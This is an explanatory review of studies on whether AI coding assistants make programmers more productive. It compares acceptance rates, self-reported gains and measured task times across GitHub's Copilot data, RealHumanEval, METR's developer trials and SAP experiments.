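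AI may also change how hard a task feels. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, students rated their mental effort after each of three increasingly difficult problems. Their ratings rose less from problem to problem with the chat assistant than with web search, although the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). Students might therefore rate a hard task as easy because AI helped them a lot, and perceived difficulty and perceived gain could then appear unrelated even if AI helped most with the hardest problems. Asking students to rate the difficulty before they use AI would reduce this problem.

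## Developers' survey answers compared with usage logs and test results

Code editors can log which suggestions a programmer sees and accepts, so a company that sells a completion tool can compare users' opinions of the tool with how they use it, without timing anyone. GitHub did this in early 2022 and found that the acceptance rate correlated better with perceived productivity than any other measure in the logs. But the correlation was weak, and a later experiment found that people could work faster with a model whose suggestions they accepted less often.

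### GitHub's survey and usage logs

Ziegler and colleagues emailed a survey to 17,420 people who were using the free trial version of Copilot, then purely a completion tool, for their everyday programming. They matched 2,047 responses, about 12% of the number of people contacted, to usage logs from the four weeks up to 12 March 2022. The respondents had a slightly higher acceptance rate than Copilot users in general.

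Users rated their agreement with 12 statements on a five-point scale. One statement was about being more productive with Copilot, and three were about working faster (in general, on repetitive tasks, and in an unfamiliar language). The others covered topics such as frustration, job fulfilment, mental effort, learning and code quality. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the rest, so the researchers averaged all 12 into a single productivity score. They then calculated how strongly each log measure correlated with this score across about 1,780 people.

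| Measure from the logs | Correlation with productivity score |
|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 0.24 |
| Share of displayed suggestions accepted and mostly unchanged after 30 seconds | 0.23 |
| Suggestions accepted per hour | 0.21 |
| Share of displayed suggestions accepted and unchanged after 10 minutes | 0.17 |
| Characters accepted per hour | 0.16 |
| Number of suggestions displayed | 0.01 |
| Share of accepted suggestions unchanged after 10 minutes | 0.00 |

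Ziegler and colleagues were surprised that acceptance rate predicted developers' reported productivity better than measures of how long accepted code lasted. They had reasoned that a suggestion wastes time if the programmer accepts it and later has to delete it.

### What a correlation of 0.24 means

Squaring the correlation shows that a straight-line relationship with acceptance rate accounts for about 6% of the variation in productivity scores. If both measures follow a bell curve and you pick two users at random, the one with the higher acceptance rate will also have the higher productivity score about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the measures were unrelated.

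The sample was large enough that the correlation is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval roughly 0.20 to 0.28). Combining acceptance rate with the best additional measure raised the share of variation explained only from about 5.9% to 6.2%.

Other accounts make the link sound stronger. In a July 2022 blog post, GitHub reported a "strong connection" between survey answers and usage data, and a "stark difference" in acceptance rate between users who reported large benefits and those who reported small ones. The post compared the averages of four groups of users, which can make a weak link look strong because averaging hides the differences within each group. De Moor and colleagues also write that acceptance rate "strongly correlates" with perceived productivity. Weisz, Kumar and colleagues (2025) go further in *Examining the Use and Impact of an AI Code Assistant*, listing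 acceptance rate among objective measures of productivity.

### Why acceptance is not output

Both measures in GitHub's correlation reflect how users reacted to suggestions. Someone who likes the suggestions will probably accept more of them and rate the tool higher, whether or not it saves time.

Everyone in the study used Copilot, and the researchers did not measure how much work each person finished. GitHub's evidence on speed came from the randomised trial with freelance developers a few months later.

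Ten minutes after accepting suggestions, the average user had left 46% of them unchanged and 76% at least mostly unchanged, and had deleted or substantially rewritten the remaining quarter or so. The acceptance rate counts all of these suggestions as successes. It also leaves out the time people spend checking suggestions, including those they reject.

The acceptance rate can change even when the tool stays the same. Users in the United States accepted 23.5% of suggestions at weekends and 21.2% during working hours. Further analysis suggested that the hour itself mattered little. People who program mostly at weekends accept more suggestions, and people accept fewer when they work outside their usual times. Acceptance rates were also higher for JavaScript and Python than for some other languages, so a team's rate may change just because it switches languages.

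Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged most of these limits and had practical reasons for using the measure. Logs cover real work, which experimental tasks may not represent. They also argued that programming is more than typing, so a rough draft that needs reworking can be worth more than a correct but obvious line that saves a few keystrokes. This could explain why users' opinions did not depend on how much accepted code survived. They recommended acceptance rate for coarse monitoring, such as comparing small changes to the model, and advised against using it as the only measure of quality.

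### An experiment with stronger and weaker models

To find out whether acceptance tracks performance, researchers have to measure both in the same people. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) did this with 243 programmers, 80% of them computer science students. Participants had 35 minutes to solve as many short Python tasks as they could in an online editor. The 17 tasks included algorithm puzzles, transformations of data tables, and changes to existing code.

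Thirty-nine people worked without AI. The others had either code completion or a chat assistant, which ran on CodeLlama-7b, the larger CodeLlama-34b or GPT-3.5, in ascending order of their scores on standard coding tests. Each combination of tool and model had about 25 to 35 people. The researchers later added a chat group with the newer GPT-4o, which was not part of the random assignment. The models could not see the task description unless participants typed it in. Participants were not allowed to search the web, which probably made AI look more useful than it would in ordinary work.

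People without AI took an average of 400 seconds per completed task. The time savings below combine the completion and chat groups for each model.

| Model | Time saving | Acceptance rate (completion) | Chat answers from which people copied code | Helpfulness (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | −2.5% | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 16% | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 20% | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

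Only the saving with GPT-3.5 was statistically significant (p = 0.04). The GPT-4o chat group saved 15% (p = 0.10).

Participants completed 3.6 tasks on average, with no significant difference between any of the groups. Mozannar and colleagues suspect that the session was too short to show one, and a rough calculation supports this. People using GPT-3.5 saved 78 seconds per task, or less than five minutes over 3.6 tasks, while a completed task took about six minutes on average. The times also leave out unfinished tasks, a weakness they share with the averages in the 2022 Copilot trial.

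The benefit seemed to depend on the kind of task. With AI, people took 26% less time on data tables and 17% less on changes to existing code, but 11% more on algorithm puzzles. The researchers call this pattern only suggestive.

### Whether acceptance and ratings tracked speed

Of the three models in the table, GPT-3.5 had the highest acceptance rate and was also the most useful. But people accepted suggestions from CodeLlama-34b least often and rated it least helpful, even though they worked faster with it than with CodeLlama-7b. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that preferences do not necessarily match performance.

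The difference between acceptance rates of 5% and 9% could be due to chance (p = 0.19). The difference in speed is better established, at least for chat. People using CodeLlama-34b as a chat assistant took 22.8% less time per task than those using CodeLlama-7b (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 38.7%), although they copied code from its answers about equally often. The experiment is therefore a counterexample to the idea that people accept more from the model that helps them more, but three models are too few to show how reliably acceptance reflects helpfulness in general.

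Participants' comments help explain the low acceptance rate. Participants using CodeLlama-34b for code completion mentioned a lack of context in 54% of their comments, compared with 32% for CodeLlama-7b and 28% for GPT-3.5. Some suggestions had nothing to do with the code above them or were in the wrong programming language. Such suggestions may be quick to dismiss, in which case they would lower the acceptance rate without taking much time.

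Accepted suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 were more likely to remain in the code over the next minute than those from CodeLlama-7b. Survival of accepted code matched the order of the models better than acceptance did in this experiment, but in GitHub's data it predicted how productive people felt less well than acceptance did. A company that wants to predict satisfaction might therefore need a different measure from one that wants to predict speed.

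Participants were 3 to 10 times more likely to accept a suggestion if they had asked for it by pressing a key. A tool could therefore raise its acceptance rate by showing suggestions only on request, even if the model didn't improve.

People performed about equally well with code completion and chat when the underlying model was similar, but they rated chat as significantly more helpful (p < 0.001). GPT-3.5 received 6.3 out of 10 as a chat assistant, above its overall average of 5.1. Each person used only one of the tools, so no one compared them directly. Still, the ratings suggest that the students Rani and colleagues surveyed could have preferred chat to code completion even if chat saved them no more time.

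### A numerical example

Suppose a programmer needs 12 minutes per task without AI, or five tasks an hour. The invented figures below show an hour's work with each of two completion tools. Tool A suggests short, obvious pieces of code, and Tool B suggests longer pieces that are harder to write.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions displayed | 100 | 40 |
| Suggestions accepted | 40 | 8 |
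| Acceptance rate | 40% | 20% |
| Time spent reading suggestions | 200 seconds (2 each) | 240 seconds (6 each) |
| Work saved by accepted suggestions | 200 seconds (5 each) | 960 seconds (120 each) |
| Net gain | 0 | 12 minutes |
| Tasks finished in an hour | 5 | 6 |

Tool A has twice Tool B's acceptance rate and five times as many accepted suggestions, but the programmer finishes no more tasks with Tool A than without AI. With Tool B, the programmer finishes one more task than without AI.

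Ziegler and colleagues point out that a tool's developer could also inflate the acceptance rate by splitting each suggestion in half and showing the second half only after the user accepts the first. Tool B would then have 16 accepted suggestions instead of eight, and still 32 rejected ones. Its acceptance rate would rise from 20% to 33%, but the programmer would still finish six tasks.

### Later findings on acceptance rate

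Many companies went on to use acceptance rate. LeadDev's *The rise* (2025), an article for engineering managers, calls it the "de facto metric" for AI coding assistants but asks whether it is fit for purpose. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* finds no consensus on a standard measure.

GitHub has become more cautious about acceptance rate. In *The road to better completions*, it explains that it optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, which could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also tracks how many accepted characters stay in the code. It reports that a newer model increased this number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%, but neither figure measures whether people finish their work sooner. Optimising for other goals can also go wrong. For example, an early version of the new model learned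 to write overly long suggestions with too many comments, and GitHub had to add penalties to stop it. GitHub's documentation for companies treats a fall in acceptance rate as a possible sign of faulty settings or less relevant suggestions, and recommends combining usage trends with surveys.

Data from the software company Zoominfo fit the concern about short suggestions. In *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo*, Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues (2025) report that developers accepted 33% of Copilot's suggestions but only 20% of the suggested lines. If both figures cover the same suggestions, the accepted ones were on average about half as long as the rejected ones. De Moor and colleagues avoid this problem by using the share of all code that comes from completion as their main measure, though long-winded suggestions can inflate that share.

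*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions were more likely to come from developers and projects with high past acceptance rates. A difference in acceptance rates between two teams may therefore reflect their working styles more than the value they get from the tool.

*Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two years of editor logs from 400 regular users of JetBrains AI Assistant, which combines completion and chat, with those of 400 people who never used it. It also surveyed 62 other developers about various AI tools. In the survey, 82% said that AI had made them more productive, and half had noticed no change in how often they edited their code. In the logs, AI users' typing increased by 587 characters a month and their deletions by 102 a month, while non-users' typing increased by 75 characters a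 month and their deletions by 7.6. AI users thus added about 17 deletions for every 100 extra characters typed, compared with about 10 for non-users.

This suggests that AI users rework their code more than many developers realise. However, the survey and the logs cover different people, and 44% of those surveyed said they edited more often. People also chose for themselves whether to use the assistant. More typing does not necessarily mean more finished work, so the logs cannot confirm that the 82% were right.

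Usage logs come closer to measuring productivity when they are compared with completed work. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, analysed 43 weeks of data from 16,223 Microsoft engineers in 2025. They counted interactions with Copilot in the editor (suggestions, typed requests and acceptances) and compared each engineer's weeks of heavier and lighter use. In weeks with at least 165 interactions, engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests than in weeks with none, after adjustment for time spent in the editor and web browser. If Copilot caused the whole difference, the increase would equal a time saving of about 29% per pull request.

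Several checks make some other explanations for the increase in pull requests less likely. Engineers' use of Copilot in programs such as Word and Outlook hardly predicted their number of pull requests, and their use of the coding tool hardly predicted their teammates' number. The increase was largest for pull requests that changed seven or more files, so engineers were probably not just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

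But Copilot shows suggestions as engineers type, so an engineer who spends ten hours writing new code will see more of them than one who spends ten hours reading code or tracking down an error, and will probably also submit more pull requests. Adjusting for hours in the editor does not remove this difference. Heilman and colleagues acknowledge that easier tasks or bursts of motivation could raise both usage and output, and that only a randomised experiment could settle the question. They also measured the volume of use, including chat, so the result does not show that engineers who accept a larger share of suggestions get more done.

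## The METR trials with experienced open-source developers

METR ran two randomised trials with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects, which avoided the ambiguity of the Microsoft usage data. In the first, from February to June 2025, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI but believed it had saved them 20% of their time. The second trial, with newer tools, suggested that AI saved time, but enough developers refused to work without AI that METR stopped trusting the method. Both trials tested chat assistants and coding agents as well as code completion, so neither isolates the effect of completion.

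### Real tasks in familiar projects

Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had high standards for new contributions. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Each developer listed bugs to fix, features to add and other work the project needed, splitting large jobs into parts of two hours or less where possible. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. The researchers then randomly decided whether to allow AI for each task, and allowed it for 136 of the 246. Because the tasks were listed before this decision, developers could not appear more productive with AI by taking on extra easy jobs or splitting one job into several.

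When they could use AI, developers mostly worked in Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI tools, and chose Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet most often. They used Cursor's agent on 55% of these tasks, its chat assistant on 48%, and code completion on the vast majority. AI use was optional, and developers prompted no model in 16% of the analysed recordings of these tasks. The trial therefore measures the effect of being allowed to use AI.

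Developers recorded how long they actively worked on each task, including time spent on changes a reviewer requested. For most tasks, the work ended only when the project could accept the code. This is a stricter standard than the one in the 2022 Copilot trial, where the code had to pass a fixed set of tests.

### Forecasts, later estimates and measured times

Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result. The experts received a detailed description of the trial and could earn more money for an accurate prediction.

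| Source of the figure | Time saving | Difference from measured saving |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts' prediction | 39% | 58 points |
| Machine learning experts' prediction | 38% | 57 points |
| Developers' forecast before the work | 24% | 43 points |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% | 39 points |
| Measured | −19% | – |

The developers forecast that tasks would take an average of about 112 minutes without AI and 85 with it, a saving of 24%. After weeks of experience, they still estimated a saving of 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was available, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The perception gap between the estimated saving and the measured slowdown is therefore 39 percentage points, which METR's later publications often round to 40.

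The interval only just excludes zero, so the slowdown itself is not very firmly established. The evidence that developers overestimated AI's benefit is stronger. If AI slowed them by just 2%, the perception gap would be 22 points, and if it slowed them by 39%, the gap would be 59 points. These figures treat the developers' average estimate as exact. The freelancers in the 2022 Copilot trial, by contrast, apparently underestimated the gain.

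The question about perceived savings was clearer than the one in 2022. Developers entered 2 if AI had made them twice as fast, 0.5 if half as fast, and 1 if it had made no difference. An answer of 1.25 corresponds to a time saving of 20%.

As with the 2022 estimates, averaging the answers before converting them to times would overstate the perceived saving. For example, answers of 2 and 0.5 average 1.25, which converts to a 20% saving, but converting each answer first gives an average of 25% *more* time. The order would matter only if the answers varied widely, and Becker and colleagues do not specify which they used. Even if the perceived saving were zero, it would still differ from the measured result by 19 percentage points.

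### Adjusting for task difficulty

A simple comparison of average times gives a much larger slowdown, 34%, partly because the tasks with AI happened to be harder. Developers had forecast that these tasks would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the other tasks. A difference this large often arises by chance (p = 0.28), but it still distorts the comparison.

To correct for it, Becker and colleagues used the forecasts as a measure of difficulty. They fitted this equation to the 246 tasks:

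*log(actual time) = a + b × AI + d × log(forecast time without AI) + error*

*AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI on the task and 0 otherwise. The forecast term accounts for differences in task length, and *b* captures the remaining difference between the two conditions. Because the equation uses logarithms, *b* describes a proportional change. A value of about 0.174 means that AI multiplied completion time by e^0.174, or 1.19.

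Adjusting for something that AI had influenced could bias the result. The forecasts avoid this problem because developers made them before they knew which tasks they would do with AI. The adjustment also makes the estimate more precise, since much of the variation in completion time comes from differences between the tasks.

The difference in difficulty explains only part of the drop from 34% to 19%. If actual times rise in proportion to forecasts, correcting for the longer tasks would reduce the slowdown to about 22%. The rest of the drop probably comes from the logarithms, which give a few very long tasks less influence than a simple average does. Becker and colleagues tried several other forms of the equation and got similar results.

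### Good judgement of tasks, poor judgement of AI

The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. However, they were wrong about the direction of AI's effect on completion time.

The developers had some idea of where AI would help. Becker and colleagues divided the tasks into three groups by how much time the developers expected AI to save. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected to save at least a third of their time. It did slow them down in the middle group, and the slowdown was largest where they had expected to save the least. Their forecasts were too optimistic overall, but a manager could still reasonably use them to choose which tasks to give to AI.

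### Familiar tasks and lost time

The researchers labelled the developers' activities in 84 hours of usable screen recordings. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it, and were idle somewhat more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor's AI generated. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding everything and writing the code by hand.

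Developers who know a project well have less to gain from AI help. Before each task, participants rated their experience with that type of work from 1 (never done it) to 5 (expert). The slowdown was greater on tasks they rated 4 or 5. Their comments were consistent with this. One developer who was using a Git feature for the first time thought the task would have taken three hours longer without AI. Another, who maintained a specialised part of a project, saw "no way agent mode can do better than me".

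The statistical support for this finding is weak. Developers gave these ratings for only the latter half of the tasks. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, which raises the risk of chance findings. They warn that the trial was too small to test so many subgroups reliably, and they call the evidence on familiarity moderate.

Developers also rated how much they needed to look things up, from 1 (extensive research) to 3 (none). Becker and colleagues report a greater slowdown where the need was low, but they describe ratings of 1 and 2 as low need, which reverses the scale. This is probably a wording error, since a greater slowdown on tasks that needed little research matches the developers' comments.

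Familiarity with the code is one of five explanations that Becker and colleagues consider likely. The others are excessive optimism about AI, the size and complexity of the projects, unreliable AI output, and the AI's lack of unwritten knowledge about the code. All except optimism depend on the setting or the tools, so the result is weak evidence about new projects, unfamiliar code or better models.

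### Objections to the first trial

The trial had only 16 developers, and the effect varied among them, with three quarters working more slowly when they used AI. The confidence interval became somewhat wider when Becker and colleagues used a method that treats the developers as a random sample from a larger population. Since the original interval began at a 2% slowdown, it is uncertain whether most experienced developers would have been slower.

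Several other objections concern the measurements. The researchers checked these by repeating the analysis in different ways.

| Possible problem | Check | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Developers misreported their working time | Use the length of screen recordings | 25% |
| Cursor was an unfamiliar editor | Include only people who used similar editors with and without AI | 24% |
| Developers left assigned tasks unfinished | Include only people who left none unfinished | 21% |
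| Some tasks had no review time yet | Add an hour to these tasks in one condition only | 14% or 23%, depending on the condition |
| An early batch used another method of random assignment | Exclude those 25 tasks | 20% |

The first check matters most for the perception gap. On the same subset of tasks, the developers' own time reports showed a slowdown of 24%, almost the same as the slowdown measured from the recordings. The developers knew how long they had worked but misjudged how long the same work would have taken without AI.

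Limited experience with the tools is harder to rule out as a cause of the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, although 93% had used tools such as ChatGPT. METR gave everyone basic training, and developers with earlier Cursor experience were slowed down by a similar amount. Excluding up to the first eight tasks each developer did with AI also changed the result little. These checks make it unlikely that a few hours of practice would have removed the slowdown, but they provide little evidence about the effect of hundreds of hours.

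The estimated speedup from AI was roughly zero for the two developers who reported more than 50 hours of Cursor experience. One was about 25% faster with AI and was the only developer known to have that much experience when the study was published. The other was slower with AI and reported more than 100 hours after publication, correcting an earlier answer. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, still attributes the developers' overestimate partly to inexperience with AI, but offers no new evidence for this.

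Developers may also have done more on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16). Kwa later compared tasks by the ten developers with suitable data in both conditions and estimated that they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code with AI. If the extra code was useful, the 19% increase in completion time overstates the loss in productivity, but the code may equally have been a wordier way to do the same thing. Developers who said that AI had led them to expand their tasks had a smaller slowdown than the others, which counts against the idea that larger tasks caused the slowdown.

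### The second trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex were becoming common. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February. Ten of the original developers took part, along with 47 new ones whose projects included smaller and newer codebases. The 57 developers did more than 800 tasks. METR again decided at random whether to allow AI on each task, but paid only $50 an hour.

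| Group | Change in completion time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither result from the second trial excludes a slowdown. The evidence that AI's effect changed between the trials is stronger. Among returning developers, tasks with AI took 0.82 times as long as tasks without it, compared with 1.19 times for the whole group in the first trial. The ratio fell by 31%, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 50% if the two results are treated as independent. Better tools are an obvious explanation, but the developers had also gained experience, and the ten who returned may not have been typical of the original 16.

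Some participants in the second trial reported very large gains. METR did not publish an average of their estimates, so the trial's perception gap cannot be compared with the 39-point gap in the first.

### Developers who would not work without AI

More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said in surveys that they had not submitted certain tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

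In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI saves no time on six of them and 70% on the other four, so it saves 28% overall. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks that suit AI, the saving on the remaining seven is only 10%. Random assignment cannot correct this because it happens after the developer has chosen which tasks to submit. The trial's estimate can therefore be accurate for the submitted tasks but far too low for the developer's work as a whole.

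The measured time savings also shrink when the developers keenest on AI decline to take part. METR (2026) therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on these developers' time savings. The lower pay, $50 instead of $150, probably made the problem worse because it gave developers less incentive to work without AI. The difference in pay also makes the two trials harder to compare.

Developers may be unwilling to work without AI even if it does not save them time. In the first trial, 69% of developers kept using Cursor afterwards, although AI had slowed the group down on average, and some had found that it made work less effortful. METR's argument requires only that AI helps more than usual on the tasks developers withhold, not that developers know how much time it saves. In the first trial, they could roughly predict which tasks AI would help with more.

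Other problems affected the measurements of submitted tasks. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others produced code of different quality, or with more tests or documentation, depending on whether they could use AI. Developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, and had difficulty saying how long each task had taken. These problems may not all bias the result in the same direction, and METR judged them less serious than the missing developers and tasks.

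### A reanalysis by predicted saving

METR published the data, so others could look for signs of the bias. The blog post *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) tested whether AI helped more on tasks where developers expected it to. The estimated time saving was 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest.

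The direction of the difference supports METR's explanation, because withholding tasks with high forecasts lowers the measured average if those tasks benefit more from AI. But the difference is weak evidence. TFD did not calculate confidence intervals and chose the one-hour threshold after trying others, partly because it gave a larger difference. A threshold in minutes also favours long tasks, since AI cannot save an hour on a task that takes 45 minutes.

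TFD then roughly estimated how much the missing data might matter. It assumed that half of all tasks and half of all developers were missing, and that their savings would have been near the top of the observed range, which reached an estimated 25% for developers. Under these assumptions, the overall saving rises from 6% to about 20%. TFD deliberately chose values that would produce a high figure and does not present it as a best guess. The true saving could still be higher than 20%, because the withheld tasks may have included savings far larger than any in the data, like the task that would take two hours with AI instead of 20.

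### METR's evidence since the second trial

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed up developers materially, but that the trial method has become unreliable. METR based the first conclusion on the measured times, interviews with participants, and its knowledge that the missing work was likely to favour AI. The size of the gain remained unclear, and METR turned to other methods.

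In January 2026, METR collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts of real work by seven of its own technical staff. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI, and METR compared this with the time the staff had spent. The estimated speedups ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, equivalent to time savings of 33% to 92%.

METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound because the model usually gave longer time estimates than people did for the same work, and because staff used Claude Code on jobs that suited it, including some they would otherwise have skipped. When several staff members estimated their own speedup, every estimate was below the figure from the transcripts. People's estimates are therefore not always the most optimistic, although here they were compared with another estimate rather than a measured time.

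The transcripts also suggest a benefit that both trials could have missed. The person with the largest estimated time saving ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. Timing tasks one by one captures little of the benefit of an agent finishing work while its user does something else.

Surveys don't require taking AI away from anyone, but they rely on people's own estimates of their gains, which were wrong in the first trial. In METR's early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025. That was the middle of the first trial, in which experienced developers were slower with AI. The two results concern different people and different outcomes, so both could be right. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey, possibly because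 they knew about the gap between perceived and measured gains. The researchers also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. They could find public work by two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains.

Kwa estimated the productivity gain from the amount of code people produce. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, their total output under a standard economic model would be 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the old level. Employees' own median estimate in March was 4 times. Allowing for wordier code and smaller gains on high-stakes work lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2 times. Other METR researchers disagree with some of the assumptions.

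METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, much of which Anthropic redacted before publication. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. This is evidence that AI now helps skilled teams considerably, but the estimate measures how fast models improve, not how long a developer takes to complete a task.

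The most recent experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the refusal problem by letting everyone use AI. In this pilot from late November, METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that trains a language model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which is 45% less time. The pilot measures how much a better model can help on one demanding task, but it can't measure how much time either model saves because no group worked by hand. The 39-point perception gap therefore still describes developers using the tools of early 2025.

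## Workplace experiments that recorded both reports and results

In METR's first trial, developers' estimates of how much time AI had saved them were off by 39 percentage points. Professionals in other studies answered easier questions, such as how demanding a task was or how productive they had felt, and their answers agreed with the results more often. Developers at the software company SAP rated short tasks as less demanding when they used Copilot in ways associated with shorter completion times. In a longer experiment with a Java program, regular AI users finished sooner and felt more productive. At Microsoft, however, engineers came to like Copilot more over three weeks, with no clear change in their logged activity.

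### Six kinds of short task at SAP

*Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and Arnrich, 2025) describes a four-day study of 22 SAP employees in California, nearly all of them software developers. Participants attended one session on the first day and another on the last, and did their normal work in between. Each session had six short tasks in random order: writing Java code, debugging, documenting code, writing tests, summarising an email or meeting, and brainstorming. For the programming tasks, the researchers used measures of code complexity to choose about equally demanding problems.

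Half the participants worked without Copilot in the first session, and everyone had it in the second. Copilot offered both code completion and a chat assistant, with GPT-4o as the default model, and participants could use either or both. The researchers reviewed about 66 hours of screen recordings to record how long each task took, whether the participant finished it, and how often they used each kind of help. Participants filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire after every task.

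The table compares tasks done with Copilot to tasks done without it. Its percentages are converted from estimates on a logarithmic scale, and the intervals are approximate.

| Use of Copilot | Time saving | 95% confidence interval | Reduction in workload score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion only | 37% | 14% to 54% | 45% |
| Chat only | 36% | 19% to 49% | 34% |
| Both | 20% | −12% to 43% | 12% (not significant) |

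Brandebusemeyer and colleagues conclude that combining the two kinds of help reduces the benefit. Workload was significantly higher with both than with completion alone (p = 0.006), which supports this conclusion. But the time taken did not differ significantly among the three ways of using Copilot, so the smaller time saving with both may be due to chance.

Participants also chose how to use Copilot, often in response to how the task was going. The researchers observed that people who used both kinds of help had mostly switched because the first disappointed them. Trouble with a task may therefore have led to combined use, rather than combined use causing the trouble.

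The finding on heavy use has the same weakness. Tasks without Copilot took 343 seconds on average. Tasks with completion alone were faster than this when they involved up to 13 suggestions, as were tasks with chat alone when they involved up to six prompts. Beyond those numbers, they were mostly slower. Long chats take time, but people who are stuck also ask more questions, so difficulty may explain some of the slowdown.

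Comparing the two groups directly would avoid this problem. Before combining the data, the researchers found no significant difference in completion time between the groups or between the sessions, even though half the participants had no Copilot in the first session. These checks make the savings in the table less certain, although with about eleven people in each group, they could have missed a real benefit.

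The statistical model adds to the uncertainty because it adjusts for the number of suggestions and prompts. A task done without Copilot has neither, so it cannot be matched with a Copilot task that has the same number of prompts. If longer tasks involve more prompts, this adjustment makes the time saving look larger than it was.

Only chat was clearly associated with finishing more tasks. It multiplied the odds of finishing by about 3.3, which would raise a finish rate of 50% to 77%. Code completion alone had no significant effect. The evidence for chat is modest, since the overall test for differences between the ways of working narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059).

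Debugging took nearly twice as long as writing code, and participants finished it less often. But the model includes task type and Copilot use as separate effects, so it cannot show whether Copilot helped more with debugging than with coding.

The tasks were simpler than the participants' normal work, and everyone used a laptop with a German keyboard, unfamiliar to the US-based developers. The researchers expect this to have affected all conditions equally. But code completion replaces typing, so the keyboard may have made it look more useful than it would be on a developer's own machine.

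### Workload and productivity ratings at SAP

Participants' workload ratings broadly matched the recordings. Using only one kind of help was associated with shorter times and lower workload scores, and participants gave higher scores to tasks that took longer. It is easier for people to rate workload in line with recordings than to estimate time saved accurately, because they can rate how demanding a task was without imagining how long it would otherwise have taken.

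On the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire, the scale for one's own performance runs in the opposite direction to the other five, and some participants noticed this only after several tasks. The researchers corrected the errors that participants reported, but others may have made the same mistake without realising it.

A later paper, *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, analyses the same 22 people and the same recordings, so it does not confirm the results independently, but it adds the participants' opinions of each kind of help. On a scale from 1 to 5, they agreed about equally that completion (4.5) and chat (4.3) saved time, and the measured savings were also nearly identical. They agreed more strongly that completion made them more productive (4.33 against 3.8), but the measured times show no similar difference. Half of the participants gave these ratings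 after only two practice tasks with Copilot, so the ratings and the recordings cover partly different work.

Between the sessions, participants recorded 445 everyday tasks, 120 of which involved an AI tool of their choice. They rated both their productivity and their mental effort higher when they used AI. But they used AI for 55% of development tasks, such as coding and testing, and for only 8% of meetings, messages and other work, so the comparison is partly between different kinds of work.

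For development tasks alone, the later paper found no significant difference in perceived productivity, which averaged 3.93 out of 6 with AI and 3.72 without it (p = 0.28). Mental effort was still higher with AI, at 4.72 out of 7 compared with 4.14 (p = 0.008).

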